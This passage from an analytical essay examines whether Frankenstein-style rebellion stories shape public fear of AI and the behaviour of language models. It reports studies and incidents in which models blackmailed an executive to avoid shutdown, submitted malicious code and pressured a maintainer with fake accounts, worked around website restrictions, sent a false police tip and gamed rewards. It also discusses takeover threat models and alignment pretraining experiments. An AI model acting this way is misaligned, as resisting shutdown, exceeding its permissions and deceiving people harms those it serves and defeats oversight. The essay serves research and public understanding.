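Human writing also contains moral scruples. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he took from Russell. The model said it would not and explained why this would be wrong. Thorstad thinks systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to do something terrible in pursuit of a badly worded goal. But the exchange tests only what a model says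 it would do, which may differ from what it would actually do.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online material, rejects the idea that AIs will take revenge on humanity for making them work without pay. This idea would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but they say that nobody should simply assume an AI has humanlike emotions. They expect AI to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect or as a step towards something else.

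Yudkowsky and Soares are just as critical of people who think of AI as a mere machine. In 1989, the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996, the IBM computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way that struck him as wonderful and extremely human, and the following year it beat him in a match. Deep Blue played as though it wanted to win because it searched through enormous numbers of positions, though it had no love of chess and no wish to prove itself. Contrary to Pinker's version of their worry, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an advanced AI will understand what its operators mean, but they worry that it won't care.

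Deep Blue shows that a machine can pursue a goal very well without human feelings. But it is a poor guide to whether language models have anything like those feelings, because its programmers understood its code in detail and it wasn't trained on human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares advise people to look at how an AI is made and how it behaves. Language models are trained on human writing, which gives at least some reason to expect humanlike motives.

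### What models have done

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known one, a model with a goal to pursue worked as an email assistant at a fictional firm. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and meant to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The survey passages in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which are based on Anthropic's report, state that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

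The blackmail was meant to prevent the shutdown, so it doesn't look like revenge. It resembles the creature's threats on the glacier more than the murders. It could count as liberation in the narrow sense of escaping someone's power to switch the model off. But the models were trying to stay in their jobs, which a rebellious servant would presumably want to leave.

Instrumental convergence explains part of this result, but it explains less well why some models still resorted to blackmail in another version of the experiment, where the emails said that the replacement model would share the same goal. Bostrom expects software agents to care more about preserving their goals than about preserving themselves, and here being replaced didn't threaten the goal. The models may have learned to fight for survival from human writing. If so, this experiment is some of the better evidence for premise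 5.

The scenario was artificial and left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so they may have treated it as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55 per cent of those runs) than when it wrote that it was being tested (6.5 per cent).

During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute describes the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) and says that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a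 severe form of dishonesty".

The model had no connection with the maintainer, so it had no reason for revenge or escape. Manipulating someone with fake accounts is a small act of domination, but the model seems to have done this to get the code accepted. Of the four descriptions, overzealous pursuit of a task fits best, though it is a mild term for deceiving a stranger.

When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often answered that attacking would be harmful. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, since a model can give the right moral answer and then act against it. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that an AI may know what people want without acting on it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they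 were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude also took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. A model gains neither freedom nor power by doing this, and Claude had no quarrel with the police. Working around a restriction to finish a job is overzealous in the ordinary sense, and also what Omohundro expected of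 a capable system that meets an obstacle.

These cases show little sign of the creature's grievances. The models could still have had humanlike motives, because the reports describe conduct, and similar conduct can have different causes. A model planning a revolt would also try to keep it out of such reports.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, fears that AI could take over without having a grievance. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

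Much simpler systems have done this for years. Thorstad describes one meant to water tomatoes that was rewarded for seeing few dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, meant to stack one toy brick on another, got its reward by turning the brick on its end. He argues that we can learn little about advanced AI from such examples because they depend on very simple systems. That argument is harder to maintain after the 2026 incidents, since those models were far from simple, though none of them did anything close to taking over.

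The reasoning about the coffee robot also explains how a model could go from cheating on a test to taking over. If a model pursues a high score, it has a reason to deceive the people who grade it and, if it becomes powerful enough, to take control of the grading. People who could lower the score or retrain the model would be obstacles. Treating such a model more kindly, as Victor should have treated the creature, might be right for other reasons, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to cheat. To do that, its developers would have to change what they reward.

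## What the story does to people and to AI systems

A story can affect what happens even if it is a poor forecast. *Frankenstein* may have taught people to fear artificial minds, and it may also teach AI systems, which learn from human writing, how an artificial mind is supposed to behave. Researchers have studied the first effect mostly by asking people what they think, which shows that people are afraid but not where the fear came from. They can test the second effect by training two AI systems on different text and comparing them.

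### A questionnaire named after Frankenstein

In 2004 the robotics researcher Frédéric Kaplan suggested that Western cultures treat the act of creation as taboo, whereas the Japanese judge each invention on its merits. The name for the Western attitude, "Frankenstein syndrome", came from debates about genetic engineering. It resembles Asimov's Frankenstein complex, except that people fear making the thing at all, whether or not it turns on anyone.

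Researchers in Britain and Japan then tried to measure the attitude. They first asked 335 people in the two countries how they would feel if humanoid robots became widespread. *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues) reports that the British were less negative overall but didn't want robots to do work that called for empathy, care or independent decisions. The researchers turned the answers into the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, 30 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Social acceptance of humanoid robots in Japan* (Nomura, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2012) introduced the questionnaire with a survey in which older Japanese people had higher hopes for robots than younger people did, and thought better of the people developing them.

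None of the 30 statements mentions the novel or a film of it. Most are about practical matters, such as jobs, laziness, care for the elderly and whether developers are trustworthy. Two call the development of humanoid robots blasphemous, which is close to the moral of Peake's play. Only one resembles the rebellion reading: "I feel that in the future, society will be dominated by humanoid robots."

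In *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire*, Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn found that the Japanese objected to robots on principle more than Westerners did, the opposite of what we should expect if Kaplan is right. They compared 146 Westerners with a sample drawn from 1,000 Japanese respondents. On the statements about blasphemy, forbidden research and domination by robots, the Japanese averaged 3.06 and the Westerners 2.55. Both averages are below the neutral 4, so neither group found these objections very persuasive. The Westerners also agreed more with the positive statements, averaging 4.97 against 4.29 for the Japanese.

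The researchers still saw some support for Kaplan in the correlation between Westerners' answers. Westerners who agreed with the positive statements tended to reject the negative ones (a correlation of −0.39), while among the Japanese the two were unrelated (0.01). Syrdal and his co-authors took this to mean that Westerners react to humanoid robots in general rather than to particular uses of them. But a general liking or dislike of new gadgets would produce the same pattern without any taboo on creation.

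The next survey reversed part of the result. In early 2014 a survey company recruited 100 people in each country, half in their twenties and half in their fifties. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn report in *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* that this time the British felt more negative than the Japanese about what robots would do to society, and that the two countries did not differ on the religious objections. The Western volunteers in the earlier survey had come through social media and a university's intranet and were 28 on average, so they may have been keener on robots than most people.

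When analysing the 2014 answers, the researchers dropped the statement about robots dominating society from their scales because it didn't clearly belong to any of them. Agreement with it correlated about as strongly with hopes for robots as with negative feelings about them, so some people apparently expect robots to take over and don't mind much.

### What the public expects of AI

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK about eight things AI might do. The study labels one of these "Uprising", but the statement said only that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44 per cent had come across this idea, 45 per cent were concerned by it and 7 per cent were excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent unlikely. More people (51 per cent) were concerned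 that they would come to rely too much on machines, which would then replace humans in jobs and relationships.

The statement describes computers with more power than people but doesn't mention a revolt. Someone who agrees with it might be imagining Butler's machines rather than Čapek's robots, so the 45 per cent can't be counted as believers in the rebellion reading.

The survey also gives slight evidence of where the ideas came from. When respondents described AI as they would to a friend, 14 of them mentioned fiction. All the works they named were films or television series: *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* six times, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* twice each, and *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* once each. Nobody named *Frankenstein*. Cave and his co-authors warn that 14 people are too few to support a conclusion and recommend further research into which stories gave people their hopes and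 fears. Some of these films show Shelley's influence, but a person can learn to fear machines from *The Terminator* without having heard of her.

By September 2026 the fear was common in the United States. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17 per cent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival. Most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is the closest of these findings to a fear of takeover.

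Americans in both the Quinnipiac and CBS polls worried even more about people using AI to harm others. This fear is closer to del Toro's view of Victor than to anything the creature does. It is also hard to trace the fears in these polls to a book. Politico conducted its poll while current and former Anthropic employees were warning in the news that AI could kill everyone, so respondents' fear could have come from those warnings rather than from the novel. We also can't use the polls to measure how much fear has grown since 2019, because they used different questions in a different country.

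### Scientists and legislators

Peter Nagy and his colleagues at Arizona State University interviewed scientists whose work resembles Victor's about what the story means to them. They invited 81 scientists at an American public research university, and 12 agreed, from fields such as biotechnology, robotics and AI. The interviews lasted about an hour each and led to two papers. The first (Nagy, Wylie and colleagues, 2018) describes the story as a stigma that makes some sciences look dangerous. The second, *Facing the Pariah of Science* (Nagy, Wylie and colleagues, 2019), argues that Victor is a "feared self" for scientists, a person they are afraid of becoming and can measure themselves against.

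Eight of the 12 described Victor as an irresponsible scientist who loses control of his experiment and creates a monster. A cancer researcher took the story as a warning that arrogance can make scientists forget the suffering their work might cause. Others were somewhat drawn to Victor. An immunologist associated him with discovery outside the constraints of institutions, but recognized the danger of working that way. All 12 thought scientists need strict rules.

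Some of the scientists were clearly thinking of the films. One who works on robotics and AI said the name immediately made them think of Victor, the creature on a table, electricity and Igor. A genetic engineer liked the story but didn't remember much of it. Those in robotics and AI thought the public applies the Frankenstein label to combining machines with human flesh, but not to building robots. If they are right, most people still associate the story more with bodies than with artificial minds.

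The interviewers raised the subject themselves, with questions such as "What does Frankenstein tell us about science?", so the answers can't show how often scientists think of Victor unprompted or whether thinking of him makes them more careful. The dozen who accepted the invitation may also have been more interested in such questions than the 69 who didn't.

Legislators have used the story too. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose new laws, begins its reasons with "Mary Shelley's Frankenstein's Monster". It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* procedure file. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a comment on a site for technology lawyers, asked whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators.

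The joke is a little unfair. The opening sentence says only that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines, and the resolution is mainly about practical problems such as who should pay when a robot injures someone. It notes that existing law can't hold a robot itself liable and looks for a responsible human, such as the maker, owner or user. It treats Asimov's Laws as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody can convert those laws into machine code. It also insists that humans keep control of intelligent machines at all times, but that demand would make sense even if Shelley had never written Frankenstein. The Parliament could have left out the reference to the monster and made the same recommendations.

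The interviews and the resolution show that scientists and politicians refer to *Frankenstein* and expect others to recognize it. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to show that the novel causes fear of AI, in which some people would read it, others would read a different book, and researchers would compare their opinions afterwards. The result is hard to guess because the creature pleads his case at length in the novel, and some readers might become more sympathetic to artificial beings.

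### How a language model could learn the part

A language model's training data probably includes more stories about rebellious machines than any person has read. From these stories the model learns, among other things, how AI characters usually behave. If many of its training documents show an AI fighting back after discovering that someone plans to shut it down, the model learns that resistance tends to follow such a discovery.

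Developers usually begin a session by telling the model that it is an AI assistant, which also tells it what sort of character to write as. If it then reads an email about its own shutdown, its training may make resistance the most likely continuation. A model that can only chat would produce a speech, but one connected to an email account can send a threat to a real person.

Developers try to prevent this with later training. The risk is greatest in situations this training didn't cover, where the model may fall back on what it learned earlier about AIs in general. Researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment, because people's descriptions of dangerous AI help produce it.

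The creature was lonely long before he saw himself in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, but a model could copy a rebel from a story without any such history. It might act like the rebel even if its developers have treated it well, and a model trained on different stories might not, even if they have treated it badly. So this mechanism gives some support to premise 5, that AI will be like the mind in the rebellion reading. It gives none to premise 3, that an inferior position will make such a mind fight, because the inferior position would only be part of the story the model copies.

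### A controlled test

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading models have, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The first version trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the researchers filtered out documents that discussed AI or described other nonhuman intelligences unfavourably, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9 per cent of the main collection. The other two versions trained on the ordinary text plus millions of documents that other AI models had written for the experiment, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents took forms such as research papers, news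 articles, science-fiction passages and film plots. In one set, an AI faced with a high-stakes choice did the harmful thing, while in the other it did the right thing, often after considering the alternative.

The researchers then gave each version 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or to its own while the evaluators believe otherwise. The added documents included situations similar to 2,671 of these. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action.

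| Training text | Questions with similar documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect, and only on the questions they resembled. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a very large effect, which extended to the other questions too. A model answering at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the 51 per cent looks more like a lack of preference than a tendency to rebel. The models trained on ordinary text were also fairly close to chance.

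The filtered version provides the best evidence of how existing writing about AI affects a model. With that writing removed, the rate of harmful choices fell by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, so the writing seems to make a model's choices worse. But the filter removed fiction together with news and research on AI safety, some of which describes in detail how an AI might deceive its makers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fiction from that of research warning about AI.

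Filtering such writing out of the training data also worked much less well than adding examples of well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered data included few AIs in difficult positions, so the model learned little about what could go wrong. The AIs in the added documents often recognized a temptation and gave a reason for resisting it.

All four versions then went through the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. Somewhat surprisingly, the version trained on examples of badly behaved AIs also made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But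 when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, they found a lasting increase in harmful choices.

These results come from tests in which models chose between two written options. The models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, and training cost too much to repeat the runs and see how much the figures vary by chance. The models' further training was also simpler than what the leading companies use. The study shows that writing about AI can change what a model says an AI would do, but not that it makes a powerful model rebel.

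### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic offered an explanation of why its Claude 4 models had blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three possible causes. The company's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training on other tasks might have produced the behaviour as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the models fell back on what they had learned from the text they were first trained on.

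Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in Claude 4's safety training. Almost all of it consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail test the model was working alone with an email account. They suppose that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in such a story would. They think it "most likely" learned to make these predictions from science fiction.

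In a related test, where a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This could be because safety training taught the model how Claude behaves but left its picture of other AIs largely unchanged.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change that picture by training models on invented stories in which AIs behave well, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, none of which the creature does well. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure these skills matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

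The press made the explanation sound more certain than it was. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Euronews headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026), is even stronger. In the technical report, the main cause is a gap in Anthropic's own training, and science fiction is the likely source of what filled it. This matters for responsibility because a company chooses its training and can't expect novelists to write with its products in mind.

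Kutasov and colleagues showed that good stories help, but that doesn't prove that bad stories caused the harmful behaviour. They also didn't remove science fiction from a model's training to check whether the blackmail stopped. A child who hits other children may stop after hearing stories about kindness, even if he never learned to hit from a book. Another of their remedies used no stories. They trained a model on conversations in which it gave thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, and the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests fell from 22 to about 1 per cent.

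Their case against the other two explanations is also incomplete. They point out that models kept improving during further training, which they would not expect if that training were the problem. But that training was aimed at making models harmless, so it could hardly reveal a bad side effect of training on other tasks, such as those that reward a model for getting results by any available means.

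Instrumental convergence is a serious alternative to the story explanation. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce a sample of reasoning in which a model with the goal of serving American interests reasons that a shutdown would stop it from doing so, and that it therefore has to prevent the shutdown. The coffee robot reasons in the same way, and it could do so without having learned from any story. Fiction better explains the blackmail that occurred even when the replacement model would share the same goal. Both causes may have contributed, since a model could learn from fiction that an AI with a goal should protect itself and then work out how.

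The test was also unusually like a story, perhaps because of its purpose. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). A scenario designed to grip policymakers may also resemble the fiction a model learned from. The earlier finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real doesn't rule out the influence of fiction, because characters in a story usually believe their situation is real too.

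Fiction is a less obvious explanation for some later misconduct by AI models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. Rebellious machines in films don't usually help people commit fraud. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat for reward if its training encouraged cheating, the danger Christiano emphasizes.

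### Frankenstein's own share

Neither Tice's nor Kutasov's experiments isolate the effect of *Frankenstein*. They add or remove whole classes of writing about AI, so they can't show what a model would do differently if Shelley had never written the novel.

The book alone probably has a tiny effect on AI systems. The novel is roughly 100,000 tokens long. Tice and colleagues added more than 5 billion tokens about badly behaved AIs to training data, as much text as 50,000 copies of the novel. This raised harmful choices by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. The web contains many copies of *Frankenstein* and many summaries, essays and jokes about it, but it also contains a great deal about the Terminator.

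The novel never presents the creature as an AI. A model trained on the novel but not on commentary about it would have little reason to draw on the creature when told that it was an AI assistant. The connection would come from the many people who have since called him a forecast of artificial intelligence, often while describing him as a servant who turned on his master. If *Frankenstein* does influence how AI systems behave, the rebellion reading may therefore have more influence than the book itself. An experimenter could test this by training one model on the novel and another on an equal amount of commentary that treats the creature as a rebellious machine, then telling both models that they are about to be shut down.
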